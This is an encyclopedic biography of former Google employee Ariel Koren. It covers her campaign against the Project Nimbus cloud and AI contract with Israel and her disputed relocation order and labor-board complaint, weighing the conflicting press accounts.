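# Ariel Koren: from Google marketing manager to tech-worker organizer

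## Koren's work at Google and the contract that Koren came to oppose

Ariel Koren is an interpreter and labor organizer who worked at Google from 2015 to 2022 and became the best-known employee opponent of Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and artificial-intelligence tools to the Israeli government. Her last post was product marketing manager at Google for Education, which makes and markets technology for schools and teachers. While at Google, she also founded Respond Crisis Translation, a collective of translators and interpreters for asylum seekers and others in crisis. In March 2022, more than 500 colleagues backed her claim that Google had ordered her to move to Brazil as punishment for opposing the contract, and she resigned that August. Google denied retaliating, and the US labor agency that took up her complaint did not find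 that it had.

### From language classes to Google for Education

Koren worked with languages before she worked in technology. In high school she started ACTION (Active Cross-cultural Training in our Neighborhoods), a co-op in which students who grew up with another language teach it to classmates at schools that offer no such lessons. Ashoka, an organization that selects and supports social entrepreneurs, reports in its profile *Ariel Koren* (2022) that the co-op was active in six schools and that Koren speaks nine languages. The Roddenberry Fellowship's shorter profile, also titled *Ariel Koren*, lists ten, including Ladino and American Sign Language.

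After college, Koren joined Google, where she worked at Google Translate and at Google for Education. The Roddenberry Fellowship lists her role at Translate as language access project manager. At Google for Education, she led marketing for Latin America. Neither profile gives a date for her move between teams. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A worker objected to Google’s Israel military contract* (2022), she did the education job from Mexico City for two years, and Google approved her move to San Francisco at the start of the pandemic.

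The job was to promote Google's classroom tools to public school systems and the officials who run them. Ashoka credits Koren with creating Google's first major integrated education campaign in Spanish and Portuguese. According to Ashoka, the campaign helped get more than 1 million computers to public schools and led to meetings on access to technology for more than 1,000 secretaries of education. Ashoka's profile, published to introduce Koren as a new fellow, gives no source for these figures and no estimate of how many of the computers schools would have received anyway. The count of secretaries is plausible only if it includes state and municipal officials, since Latin America has about twenty national education ministries.

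Accounts of how long Koren spent at Google differ. The Alphabet Workers Union's *Jewish Google worker forced to resign after opposing company’s $1.2 billion contract* (2022), a press release from the day of the resignation, says more than seven years and gives 2015 as the starting year. Botros (2022), in *Google worker who opposed contract with Israel quits, claiming retaliation*, a Fortune article of the same day, has seven years. The Los Angeles Times had written "about six years" that March, which is a little low for someone who started in the first eight months of 2015 but not far off. The "nearly a decade" that Gizmodo printed is wrong. (The union's wording also puts her at Google for Education for the whole period, which leaves no room for the job at Google Translate. The year is probably when she joined the company.)

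According to Ashoka, Koren's unease about Google extended beyond Israel to the company's pursuit of military contracts in general and its dealings with the US immigration and border agencies. But she became an organizer over a single contract, which was unrelated to Latin American classrooms.

### Project Nimbus

A government that uses cloud computing rents storage, processing power and software in a provider's data centers instead of buying and maintaining its own machines. Israel launched Project Nimbus in 2019 to move much of its public administration to the cloud. On April 21, 2021, the Finance Ministry announced that Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had won the $1.2 billion tender. Orbach (2021), in *Amazon's AWS and Google big winners*, reported that they beat Microsoft, Oracle and IBM. Oracle and Microsoft had gone to court in the preceding week to try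 to delay the announcement.

The Israeli government said on May 24, 2021, that it had signed the contract with Amazon and Google. Officials expected to start moving data in about two months, according to *Israel signs cloud services deal with Amazon, Google* (Scheer, 2021). The plan had four phases: building the infrastructure, writing a government policy for the move, moving the systems, and then controlling and optimizing their use. In return, the two companies committed to purchases and industrial cooperation in Israel worth 20% of the contract. They were to serve the government from abroad until they had data centers in Israel, which the government wanted by 2023.

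Google announced the contract a day after the signing. Daniels (2021), in *Google Cloud selected to provide cloud services*, put the initial term at seven years, which runs to 2028, and added that Israel may extend it to as many as 23 years in total. Ministries, public authorities, government-owned companies, universities, health funds and municipalities can all buy under the agreement. Google is probably the junior partner, since Amazon (2021) announced that Israel had chosen AWS as its "primary cloud provider".

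The protests have focused more on the rest of the package than on storage. In 2022 The Intercept, an American investigative news site, obtained training materials which showed that Google was offering Israeli government departments, including the Ministry of Defense, its full set of cloud AI tools. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) lists face detection, object tracking and "sentiment analysis", which is software that is supposed to detect emotion in pictures, speech and writing. A health ministry could find ordinary uses for most of these tools, but an agency that watches a population under occupation could also use them.

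Daniels wrote of healthcare, transportation and education and did not mention the army, but the Israeli announcements in April and May both described a service for the public sector and the military. Biddle (2024), in *Israel’s leading arms makers required to use Google & Amazon cloud services*, later reported that the Ministry of Defense and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) are Nimbus customers, and that the country's leading weapons manufacturers have to buy their cloud services from Google and Amazon.

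The term that has mattered most to the contract's opponents bars Google and Amazon from halting service, in whole or in part, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. In May 2021 a journalist asked whether the companies could shut the service down, for instance under pressure from a boycott. Zviel Ganz, a lawyer at the Finance Ministry, replied that the ministry had considered such scenarios when it drew up the tender. The companies reportedly also may not refuse service to particular government bodies, which would mean Google could not drop the army while keeping the education ministry as a customer.

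### Google's defense, and what leaked documents add

Google has mostly defended the contract by describing the work as ordinary government business. A spokesperson told Time magazine in April 2024 that it was "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads" (computing jobs) related to weapons or intelligence. Google also says all cloud customers must follow its terms of service, which forbid using the product to violate people's legal rights or engage in violence.

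In the first of these statements, "not directed at" describes only what Google intends the service for. The army could still be a customer and run sensitive work on it. Boaz Maoz, Google's head of cloud business in Israel, had explained in an interview with Orbach (2021), *Only the State of Israel will decide what is done*, that the data belong to Israel, that Google does not look at or read them, and that it has no back door through which it could. Customers usually want this from a cloud provider, but it leaves Google with little way of knowing which workloads are sensitive, which makes the assurance hard to back up.

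About four months before Google signed the contract, staff prepared documents for executives that described its risks, according to a December 2024 New York Times report carried by the Deccan Herald. Google's lawyers, policy employees and outside consultants noted that the contract covered "sensitive customers" such as the Ministry of Defense and the Israeli Security Agency. They warned that the service might play a part in "the facilitation of human rights violations", and named Israel's activity in the West Bank as an example. They also worried about Google's reputation.

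The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025), published in May, draws on a confidential internal report, also written before the signing. The report's writers recognized that Google could not fully monitor Israel's use of the software or prevent its use against Palestinians. According to The Intercept, they also noted that the contract could oblige Google to stonewall other countries' criminal investigations into what Israel did with the technology. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, an international law researcher whom The Intercept consulted, discussed how the contract limited proper risk assessment, a point that the Asser Institute's *Google skips due diligence for cloud services to Israel* (2025) repeats.

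The same files describe a "Classified Team" within Google, made up of Israeli nationals with security clearances. They train with government security agencies and receive information from the state that they may not share with the rest of the company. (The forum post *Israel created a classified team inside Google* quotes these passages from The Intercept's article.) Such a team is hard to reconcile with the description of the contract as one for hospitals and buses. But it does not by itself show that Google handles classified workloads, because a provider might need cleared staff just to receive information about threats to its data centers.

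In October 2025 reporters for The Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published details of the agreement. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, found that the companies may not suspend or restrict Israel's use of their services, as the Finance Ministry's lawyer had indicated four years earlier. This also weakens Google's appeal to its terms of service, since those terms do little to prevent abuse if Google has agreed not to impose the usual penalty for breaking them.

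They also described a "winking mechanism". If a foreign court orders Google to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel, Google must send the Israeli government a payment in shekels that identifies the country. The amount is the country's international dialing code followed by enough zeros to make four digits, so an American order (+1) would mean a payment of 1,000 shekels and an Italian one (+39) 3,900. The contract's term for these payments is "special compensation", according to the version of the investigation in The Wire, an Indian news site. Both companies deny evading any legal obligation.

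How the army has used the services is harder to establish than what the contract allows. The most specific report concerns Amazon. Citing leaked documents and military sources, The Guardian reported in November 2026 that the IDF had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's servers early in the Gaza war to use Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis product, for facial recognition. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* relays the findings without mentioning Nimbus. The army told the newspaper that it does not comment on contracts or services for operational purposes. An AWS spokesperson said the company had no "visibility" into what customers run, much as Maoz had said for Google.

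The evidence on Google's side is more about access. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, describes Nimbus as supplying Israel's military and top weapons makers with advanced AI tools. Breese writes that the Ministry of Defense has used Google's tools to identify and surveil Palestinians, citing the New York Times and an advocacy group, the Center for Constitutional Rights. But the March 2024 New York Times article was about Google Photos, a free consumer service that soldiers used alongside an Israeli company's software. Anyone can open a Google Photos account, so the soldiers' use of it is little evidence about Nimbus.

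### The union, the labor board and the precedent of Project Maven

By the time Israel chose its suppliers, Google employees who objected to such contracts could turn to a new organization, the Alphabet Workers Union. The union was formed in early 2021 for workers at Google's parent company and is affiliated with the Communications Workers of America. Koren was a member. At first the union stayed out of disputes over contracts and concentrated on protections for contractors and interns. Its executive council declined to comment on Nimbus when the Los Angeles Times asked in March 2022, but by August the union was calling on Google to stop the work. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which also matters to Koren's case, is the US federal agency that investigates complaints that an employer punished workers for acting together.

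In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's part in Project Maven, a US Defense Department program that applied AI to drone footage, and Google then decided not to renew the contract. Parul Koul, then the union's executive chair, cited Maven as a precedent on the day Koren resigned.

The comparison with Maven is imperfect. Google only had to let the Maven contract expire, while Nimbus had at least seven years left and the customer had written its terms with a boycott in mind. Google's managers also gave no sign of wavering. When Orbach asked in July 2021 what would happen if employees demanded that Google cancel the contract, Maoz said that the company listened to its staff but that "the opinions of the employees don't affect the way we run our business". Google has since moved further from its 2018 decision on Maven. In April 2026, despite a petition from more than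 600 employees, it signed an agreement that lets the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose", which according to Breese includes mission planning and weapons targeting.

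## Organizing against Project Nimbus

The campaign against Nimbus grew out of an argument among Google's Jewish employees that began in 2020, before Google won the contract. Google recognizes and funds employee resource groups for staff who share a background or identity. Jewglers, the group for Jewish staff, had about 2,800 Jewish members in 2021, according to The Forward's *At Google, Jewish employees battling for influence clash over Israel*. They mostly used its mailing list to swap travel advice and recipes and to plan the company Hanukkah party, but the group also spoke to management on behalf of Jewish employees.

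### The split among Jewish employees

After the police murder of George Floyd in 2020, Google announced a $1 million donation to the Movement for Black Lives. Jewglers objected, because the movement's 2016 charter accused the United States of complicity in a genocide of Palestinians, and asked Google to pick another racial-justice organization. Google made the donation anyway. Months later it agreed to give $100,000 to each of four organizations against antisemitism that Jewglers had chosen, on the condition that nobody publicize the gifts. Koren had supported the first donation. A number of anti-Zionist members opposed the other four and formed a group of their own, Jewish Diaspora in Tech, which Google did not recognize. (The Forward calls it Jewish Diaspora Solidarity.)

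According to the union's press release, Koren started the group. But in an interview for Democracy Now!'s *No Tech for Apartheid* (2022), she named Gabriel Schubiner, a Google software engineer, and other colleagues as fellow founders. In October 2021 she said the group had more than 400 members. The Jerusalem Post later described a "small faction of about 28" and appeared to credit The Forward, whose article on the dispute does not include that number. Because the group was open to allies, the figure of 400 does not show how many Jewish employees shared its views.

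Koren told The Forward that no one had looked for an alternative to Jewglers until it seemed necessary. She said its administrators enforced a ban on political talk when people criticized Israel but routinely allowed pro-Israel messages. When she resigned in August 2022, she wrote in an open letter, which the Alphabet Workers Union quoted, that Jewglers had used its access to Google's diversity and human-resources managers to silence supporters of the Palestinians. Two days later, on Democracy Now!, she also accused Google itself of "weaponizing" its diversity programs to spread false claims of antisemitism, which she called "a tool that Google is using to protect its business interests with Israel".

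Fifteen employees gave testimonies supporting her letter. In Tech Workers Coalition's *Workers Against Project Nimbus are Sharing Stories and Organizing Action this Thursday* (2022), one of them, an anonymous Jewish worker, said that Jewglers members had shamed and bullied them since 2018 and had reported even fellow Jews to human resources.

The closest thing to a reply is what four Jewglers members told The Forward anonymously ten months before the letter. They thought the dispute was about antisemitism. "Antisemitism is not a political issue," one said. "It's a Jewish issue." Members complained that Google had never made a company-wide statement in support of Jewish staff, even in May 2021, when colleagues in Tel Aviv were running to bomb shelters and Jews were being assaulted in American streets. They had also complained of bullying after an employee posted anti-Zionist reading material.

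Some of The Forward's reporting supports Koren's charge. One employee said that the diversity team had stopped a colleague from posting the writings of Norman Finkelstein, a prominent critic of Israel. Some Jewglers also demanded that Google investigate the people who had made public an open letter by Koren's group. So members did turn to management against critics of Israel, and management seems to have acted at least once. Koren's claim to Gizmodo that Google was "extremely receptive" to pro-Israel views is harder to accept. The Jewglers who spoke to The Forward felt ignored by the company, which had gone ahead with a donation they opposed. Google declined to comment to The Forward, and without its personnel records it is hard to tell how often a Jewglers member's complaint led to a warning.

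### Letters, petitions and a day of protest

The open letter that angered those members came out on May 18, 2021, during an 11-day war between Israel and militants in Gaza. Jewish Diaspora in Tech asked Google to acknowledge the harm done to Palestinians, to fund relief for Palestinians and Israelis equally and to protect anti-Zionist speech at work. Consortium News' *Google Employees Call on Company to Cut Ties to Israeli Military* (2021) reprinted the last demand, that Google review all business contracts and end those with institutions such as the Israel Defense Forces. The demand did not name Nimbus, although Israel had announced Google's win almost four weeks earlier. The Forward counted about 600 signers, some of whom may not have worked at Google, since the letter closes in the name of "external supporters" as well as staff.

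A small group at Amazon wrote to its own executives at about the same time. Neither letter received an official response, organizers told Field (2022) in *Google, Amazon face new protests over contract with Israeli government and military*. The two groups then made contact. In June they set up a joint committee, as they recounted a year later in Tech Workers Coalition's *Workers Against Project Nimbus Calling to Community* (2022).

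In October 2021 the committee went public with an anonymous letter in The Guardian, which called on both companies to pull out of Nimbus and cut ties with the Israeli military. The letter argued that the technology would allow more surveillance of Palestinians and help Israel expand its settlements. More than 90 Google workers and more than 300 Amazon workers supported the letter when it was published, according to The Media Line's *Google, Amazon Employees Call to Cancel Project Nimbus Contract With Israel*.

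Koren was probably one of several leading organizers. The Los Angeles Times credits her with leading the drafting of the letter, and The New York Times wrote that the organizing intensified while she was on leave. Both can be right, since she could have drafted the letter on leave, and she has said that she was on leave when she first spoke out about the contract. (She dated this to November on Democracy Now!, but The Forward had already quoted her in October.) She and Schubiner were the only two Google employees who talked to reporters under their own names. Schubiner and Bathool Syed, a content strategist at Amazon, made the workers' case publicly in an article for NBC News. By then the joint committee had existed for four months and Amazon workers had supplied most of the first signatures.

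Later that month two advocacy groups, Jewish Voice for Peace and MPower Change, joined the workers to launch No Tech for Apartheid, the campaign to end the contract. More than 50 organizations endorsed it. Reported counts of employee signatures differ. Organizers told Field that more than 1,080 people at Google and 480 at Amazon had signed the joint letter. Gizmodo reports that more than 800 Google workers and 37,500 members of the public signed one of the petitions, while The Jerusalem Post gives the same figure of 800 as the combined total for workers at both companies.

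Even the highest figure is less than 1% of Google's roughly 140,000 workers. Thousands had signed against Project Maven in 2018, and Schubiner told Democracy Now! that a team of engineers close to that project had also threatened to stop work. Koren marketed classroom tools and Schubiner did AI research, so neither could delay Nimbus by refusing to do their own work.

Schubiner also sought shareholder support for a proposal to reassess Google's part in Nimbus, which went to a vote at the annual meeting of Alphabet, Google's parent company, on June 1, 2022. It received 55.3 million votes in favor and 544.7 million against, or about 9% support, according to The Jerusalem Post. The board had recommended a vote against it, and Alphabet's founders hold about half of all votes through special shares, so the result is weak evidence of what other investors thought.

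Koren's resignation on August 30 brought the campaign its widest press coverage, and the union endorsed the campaign afterwards. On September 8, workers and supporters protested outside Google and Amazon offices in San Francisco, New York, Seattle and Durham, North Carolina. Waging Nonviolence's *Tech workers demand Google and Amazon end contract that fuels Israeli apartheid* (2022) describes the protests as a response to her resignation, but J. Weekly, a Jewish newspaper in the Bay Area, reported that planning had begun before she left.

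Organizers told Eassa, a reporter for Middle East Eye, that about 690 people took part in the four cities. J. Weekly, also citing organizers and participants, reported at least 200 in San Francisco and 150 in New York, fewer than the 250 Eassa reported for each city. Many participants were not tech workers. In San Francisco, Koren told colleagues who had less to lose than their Palestinian coworkers, "You have a voice. You have the responsibility to use it."

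### Koren's case against the contract

Koren's most concrete worry was surveillance. She told Gizmodo that the tools "have the potential to expand Israel's pattern of surveillance, racial profiling" and other abuses. The best evidence for this in 2022 came from the Nimbus training slides in The Intercept's *Documents Reveal Advanced AI Tools Google Is Selling to Israel* (2022). One presentation promoted Cloud Vision, Google's image-analysis product, as able to detect "faces, facial landmarks, emotions". The demonstration was unimpressive. Given a picture of the giant grinning face at the entrance to Luna Park, an amusement park in Sydney, the software rated each of the sample emotions "very unlikely" and rated the picture more likely to show a place of worship than an amusement park.

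Google had limited Cloud Vision to face detection, which means that it can find a face in a picture but does not identify the person. That answers part of the worry. But the package also included AutoML, a tool with which customers train a model on their own data, and The Intercept reported that Israel could use it to build models for virtually any purpose. A government with a large store of labeled photographs could presumably use such a tool to recognize people. Customers can also download the finished model and run it on their own devices, where Google cannot see it. In a recorded webinar, someone asked whether Nimbus could be used to work out if a person was lying, and a Google engineer replied, "In principle: Yes." (Researchers regard AI lie detection as junk science, so this is better evidence of salesmanship than of a capability.)

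The slides do not show how Israel used any of this. Most were standard material for cloud customers, and Google did not respond to The Intercept's questions about them. Abraham (2024) reported in *Amazon, Google & Microsoft fuel Israeli military aggression* that in July 2024 the commander of the army's computing unit confirmed that it was using cloud storage and AI services from civilian technology companies in the Gaza war. Three months earlier, TIME's *Google Workers Revolt Over $1.2 Billion Contract With Israel* had found no evidence that Google's or Amazon's technology had played a part in killing civilians. The closest known match to what Koren feared is the army's reported use of facial recognition on millions of photographs of Palestinians, which took place on Amazon's servers. Koren's claim holds up as a description of what the tools made possible, but there is still little evidence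 that Google's own services were used for surveillance.

Koren and her colleagues also argued that Nimbus broke Google's AI Principles, which the company had published in 2018 after the Maven protests. At the time, these ruled out AI that was likely to cause overall harm, including weapons and some surveillance, and any application "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Because this last rule depended on an application's purpose, Google could avoid it for a general image-analysis tool, which has no such purpose until a customer gives it one. One employee told The Intercept that Google read the principles so narrowly that they did not apply to its cloud customers at all. Schubiner criticized this reading on Democracy Now!, saying that providing such power to "a violent military" was "not a neutral act".

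The critics' position looks stronger now than in 2022 because The Intercept has since reported that Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy Google hired to vet the deal, recommended withholding machine learning and AI tools from the Israeli military. Google offered them to the Ministry of Defense anyway. In February 2025, Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles, so the argument based on those prohibitions has now lost most of its force against the contract. That spring, Alphabet's board still cited the principles as a reason shareholders did not need an independent audit of how customers use its products in conflict zones.

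Koren's best-supported argument was that Google had given up control. In October 2021 she told The Forward that the contract did not let Google decide which Israeli agency used the product or for what. The internal report from before the signing supports this, noting that Google could not restrict what the Ministry of Defense or the security service moved to the cloud. A later internal report described a "limited ability for Google to walk away" and added that the government's requirements would prevail over Google's terms in any conflict. The word "limited" implies that Google could leave in some circumstances, but the company has not publicly explained what they are. Google also had a commercial reason to stay, since it estimated that an Israeli data center could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, including sales to banks and private companies.

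Koren stated the belief about work behind her organizing in her resignation letter: "Take responsibility for your company and how your labor is used" (quoted in Mondoweiss' *Google worker who protested Israel contract says she was forced to quit*, 2022). The month before, she had complained to The Intercept that Google had given employees no details about the scope of Nimbus. Her demand for details was modest and hard to refuse, because people cannot judge whether they want to work on something without being told what it is for.

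An employees' right to decide which contracts Google takes would be much harder to defend. Anna Eshoo, who represented Silicon Valley in Congress, wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in support of Koren. But she accepted that private companies choose contracts on business grounds, and defended only employees' right to object without retaliation. Koren's side could not easily claim to speak for the workforce either, because very few employees had signed and many Jewglers would have opposed them.

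### The campaign after Koren left

On April 16, 2024, six months into the Gaza war, No Tech for Apartheid held sit-ins at Google offices. More than 100 people took part in Silicon Valley, New York and Seattle, according to NPR's *Google worker says the company is ‘silencing our voices’* (2024), and Google fired 28 employees the next day. Police had arrested nine of them. The campaign soon counted about 20 more dismissals, for a total of around 50. In *Ex-Googler and Palestinian-American fired for opposing Project Nimbus speaks out*, Google told Berger (2024) that it had fired additional people, without saying how many, and that every one of them was "personally and definitively involved in disruptive activity". A Palestinian American employee using the pseudonym Oreo disputed this. He told reporters that he had gone in briefly to meet the protesters and pose for a group photo, and that Google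 then fired him by email without asking for his side.

A group of workers filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) on April 29, alleging that Google had retaliated against them for acting together. *Google, LLC* (2024), the NLRB's page for the case, still listed it as open in May 2026, with no published outcome after two years.

Berger's report on the dismissals does not mention Koren. Her last known appearances in the campaign were in September 2022, when she spoke at the San Francisco protest and held a public conversation with the writer Peter Beinart. Jewish Currents announced the conversation in *Peter Beinart & Ariel Koren on Google’s Deal with the Israeli Military*. No source shows her taking part after 2022. She may have continued to help privately, but others have led the campaign's public work since.

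Opposition has also spread to Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, returned from parental leave in August 2025 and asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She told Breese that when she posted news articles in internal channels instead, those containing the word "genocide" were removed for "aggressive language". She decided to leave when Google signed its Pentagon agreement in April 2026, so her resignation on October 20 was about more than Nimbus. Two days later, Wullman (2026), writing in Hebrew for the news site ynet, reported that a group of DeepMind employees had resigned over military sales and that others were leaving.

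Liguori spoke publicly despite a lifetime agreement not to disparage Google. In early November 2026, an executive told British staff that Google would not enforce the non-disparagement clause against former employees who criticize the company. That concession on speech is more than Koren's campaign got from Google in 2022.

Google has made no concessions on the contract itself. A company spokesperson told The Intercept in 2025 that "nothing has changed", and Nimbus was still in force in late 2026.

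## The order to move to Brazil, the labor complaint and the resignation

In early November 2021, about a month after the letter against Nimbus appeared in The Guardian, Koren joined a video call with her manager, expecting a routine weekly check-in. She later told the Los Angeles Times that the manager said the team's business in Brazil was growing and her role was moving to São Paulo. She had 17 business days to commit to the move or lose the job. Koren had just returned from leave, and she said on Democracy Now! that the call came on her second day back.

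The deadline fell around the end of November. Koren had more than three weeks, and only had to decide by then whether to move. Botros made the order sound harsher by writing that she had 17 days to relocate. It was still short notice for a move to another continent. Koren said the team's leaders had never raised Brazil with her before and had only discussed a tentative return to Mexico City after the pandemic.

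### From the first complaint to the dismissal

Koren complained to Google's human resources department on November 22. She argued that the reason given for the move was "clearly designed" to push her off the team. She accused Google of retaliating against her for her protests against Nimbus and for a March 2021 report to human resources, in which she had accused a member of her team of harassment and discrimination. The Alphabet Workers Union also helped her take the matter to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB). Representative Anna Eshoo wrote to Sundar Pichai in support of Koren on December 14, according to the Los Angeles Times.

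The dispute became public on March 15, 2022, when the Los Angeles Times reported it and Koren posted about it on Twitter. By then more than 500 Google employees had signed a petition asking the company to reverse the order to move to Brazil. Tina Wang, a program manager who helped draft the petition, said that the senior executives who received it did not respond to its demands.

By August about 750 employees and more than 25,000 people outside Google had signed the petition supporting Koren, according to the Alphabet Workers Union. The employee total is close to the 800 Gizmodo counted on a petition against Nimbus, so her support probably came mostly from people who already agreed with her about the contract. Signers could not learn from the petition why Google had moved her job.

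Google said in March that it had investigated and found no retaliation. Koren met with human resources in April. By her account, the department eventually conceded that the ultimatum had been "improper and harmful" but denied that it was a response to her activism. When she asked what had gone wrong, human resources blamed miscommunication, according to Jewish Journal's *Jewish Google Employee Quits, Claiming Retaliation for Speaking Against Google-Israel Partnership* (2022). The NLRB dismissed the charge on April 28. Koren announced her resignation on August 30.

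### Whether Koren still had to move

Accounts published on the day of her resignation conflict on whether the order still stood. Botros reported that Koren did not have to move in the end, because the São Paulo office allowed her to work remotely. According to the union's press release, she resigned because Google "refused to rescind its ultimatum" and left her to choose between moving overseas and leaving the company.

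Both can be partly right. Google seems never to have withdrawn the order, and it also seems never to have enforced it. In March, more than three months after the deadline, Koren was still employed and living in San Francisco, while complaining on Twitter that Google had "yet to rescind" the order. A Google spokesperson, Shannon Newberry, declined to tell the Los Angeles Times whether she would have to go. (World Israel News attributes to Google a statement that Koren had not been transferred, but the newspaper had reported that from its own knowledge.)

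The union's description of a forced choice fits November 2021 better than August 2022, because Koren left nine months after the deadline and neither she nor the union is known to have named a new deadline. Still, an employee in that position has good reason to worry, since permission to work from home during a pandemic can end at any time.

### What the labor board had to decide

The NLRB's docket page for case 20-CA-286745, *Google, Inc* (2021), names no employee, but the case is almost certainly Koren's. The Communications Workers of America, her union's parent organization, filed the charge on November 23, 2021, the day after her internal complaint. The agency's San Francisco office handled the case, and a spokesperson had told the Los Angeles Times that this office was investigating Koren's complaint. The dismissal letter also concerns the relocation of a role. The Jerusalem Post wrote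 only that the letter "aligned with" her case, but *Activist who says Google demanded her relocation as retaliation for anti-Israel activities*, a post on the pro-Israel blog Elder of Ziyon (2022), adds that a March article about Koren linked to the same case number.

US labor law protects employees who act together over their working conditions, whether or not they belong to a union. To prove retaliation, the NLRB's lawyers must show that an employee took part in such protected activity, that the employer knew about it, and that hostility toward it was a reason for the punishment. The employer can still win by proving that it would have imposed the same punishment anyway. The board adopted this test in Wright Line, a 1980 case.

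The law may not have protected protests against Nimbus. It clearly covers joint complaints about pay, safety or treatment at work, but employers have more freedom to decide what they sell and to whom. In a memo about another case, available through NLRB Research, the agency's lawyers wrote that efforts to influence a business's "managerial policies" or its product fall outside the law's protection. Eshoo defended a reasonable principle, the right to object, but it is broader than this reading of the law.

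The NLRB had also sided with some Google activists. In November 2019, Google fired employees who had organized and protested at the company, some of them against a contract with the US border agency. The NLRB later accused Google of breaking the law (Teachout, 2020), although Mondoweiss notes that it called only two of the firings illegal. Koren's best claim to protection was probably her activity closer to working conditions, such as the demand in May 2021 that Google protect anti-Zionist speech at work.

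Google's knowledge of Koren's activism is easier to establish. By November she had criticized Nimbus to reporters under her own name, and Parul Koul of the union said she had been "very public and outspoken within the company". But the test concerns what the people who moved the role knew when they made that decision, and Google has not publicly identified them. Koren's manager and the global director of marketing at Google for Education did not respond to the Los Angeles Times, and Newberry did not answer its questions about the decision.

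### The evidence on motive

Koren based her case partly on the timing of the order, which came about a month after the October letter and within days of her return to work. She also argued that the move made little practical sense, because the team did most of its work remotely and had no in-person events planned in São Paulo. Computer Weekly's *Google workers oppose cloud contract with Israeli government* quotes her resignation letter, in which she added that staff at the São Paulo office were still working from home.

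Her strongest evidence is what happened after the call. According to her complaint, Google told some of her colleagues within days that she would no longer have a position on the team, although she had not yet answered. When she asked why, her manager replied, "You mean you actually would consider moving to Sao Paulo?" This makes it hard to believe that the offer of a job in Brazil was sincere, but it does not show that Nimbus was the reason. A manager who wanted the role in São Paulo for ordinary reasons, and assumed that someone settled in San Francisco would refuse, might have said the same thing.

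Koren told Gizmodo that public scrutiny had made Google more "creative" about retaliation, so that it now pushed people out without firing them. Her claim is hard to test because a disguised dismissal and a clumsy relocation would look much alike from outside. In 2024 Google fired dozens of people over the Nimbus sit-ins, under far more scrutiny, which is some evidence against her claim. However, Google could accuse those workers of disrupting offices, which it could not say of Koren.

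Google's side of the story comes mostly from Koren. Publicly, the company said little except that it had investigated and found no retaliation. By Koren's account, her manager cited the growing Brazilian business, and her letter says that Google attributed the move to "business priorities". This explanation is plausible, since Koren marketed to Latin America, Brazil is the region's largest country, and she had been posted to San Francisco only since the start of the pandemic. However, it does not explain why Google wanted her to move so quickly.

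The NLRB's investigation favored Google. In its dismissal letter, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post, the NLRB found that the evidence "failed to establish the necessary causal link" and that the investigation "did not reveal evidence of animus towards the employee". Gilead Ini, in *NYT conceals evidence on embittered Google employee*, quotes the letter's stronger finding that the evidence "established" that Google's decision to relocate the role "predated the asserted protected concerted activities". This finding is stronger because activities that came after the decision could not have caused it.

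Koren replied that Google had kept her manager from speaking to the labor board. That would be a gap in the investigation, because the manager presumably knew when the plan for São Paulo began. But the NLRB can subpoena witnesses, and its investigators evidently thought they had enough evidence about the date without doing so. Koren also said that human resources had conceded the order was improper. Even if it did, that would be an admission of bad management rather than retaliation.

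The San Francisco office concluded that it could not prove a violation, so the case ended without a hearing before a judge. Ini's statement that the NLRB "ruled against Koren" is too strong, because a dismissal at this stage is weaker than a verdict. But the agency's chief prosecutor at the time, Jennifer Abruzzo, took a broad view of workers' rights, so its decision not to prosecute is still fairly good evidence in Google's favor.

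The docket also lists no appeal. An appeal would have had some chance, since the same office had dismissed another charge against Google in December 2020 and the agency partly revived it the following May, according to the NLRB's *Alphabet, Inc. and Google, Single and joint employers* (2019). But Koren may have had little to gain. The labor board can order an employer to reinstate someone with back pay but cannot impose punitive damages, according to a Fortune (2021) article on an earlier Google case, and Koren still had her job in April 2022.

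### Which activities the letter counted

The finding about dates is limited, because it depends on what the union had "asserted". Koren had publicly called on Google to support Palestinians in May 2021, less than a month after Israel announced the Nimbus contract. If the letter covered everything she had done since then, Google must have chosen São Paulo by the middle of May and waited almost six months to tell her. That is possible, but such a long delay would be odd if the relocation was urgent enough to need an answer within 17 business days.

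The letter more likely covered the October campaign. Koren said on Democracy Now! that she first spoke out about Nimbus two weeks before returning from leave. If the charge had the same timeline, Google only needed evidence that it had chosen São Paulo before she spoke out. This is easy to believe, since large companies seldom decide within two weeks to move a job to another continent.

The docket doesn't make entirely clear what kind of activity was at issue. Its only allegation is discipline under section 8(a)(3) of the labor law, which forbids employers to discriminate against workers over union membership. The charge that Google workers filed in April 2024 after the sit-ins cites section 8(a)(1), which covers joint action more generally, according to the NLRB. But the letter to Koren's union also discussed "concerted activities", so the investigators seem to have considered more than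 union membership.

On this reading, the finding defeats the claim Koren pressed hardest, that Google moved her job because she had publicly opposed Nimbus. It does not rule out that someone resented her statements in May or her report to human resources in March. The report may have been outside the NLRB's authority, because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces the laws against punishing people who report discrimination. But there is no good evidence for either motive, and the investigators found no sign of hostility toward her.

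### Criticism of the press coverage

The New York Times covered Koren's resignation in an article by Nico Grant, and critics focused on its treatment of the labor case. Ini, an analyst at CAMERA, a group that monitors the media for what it sees as bias against Israel, counted about 1,800 words. Grant wrote that Google and the NLRB had found no wrongdoing, and later that the agency had dismissed the case for insufficient evidence, but he did not mention the finding that the decision came first. Ini writes that when CAMERA complained, the editors saw no need to add it. Elder of Ziyon called the omission "journalistic malpractice".

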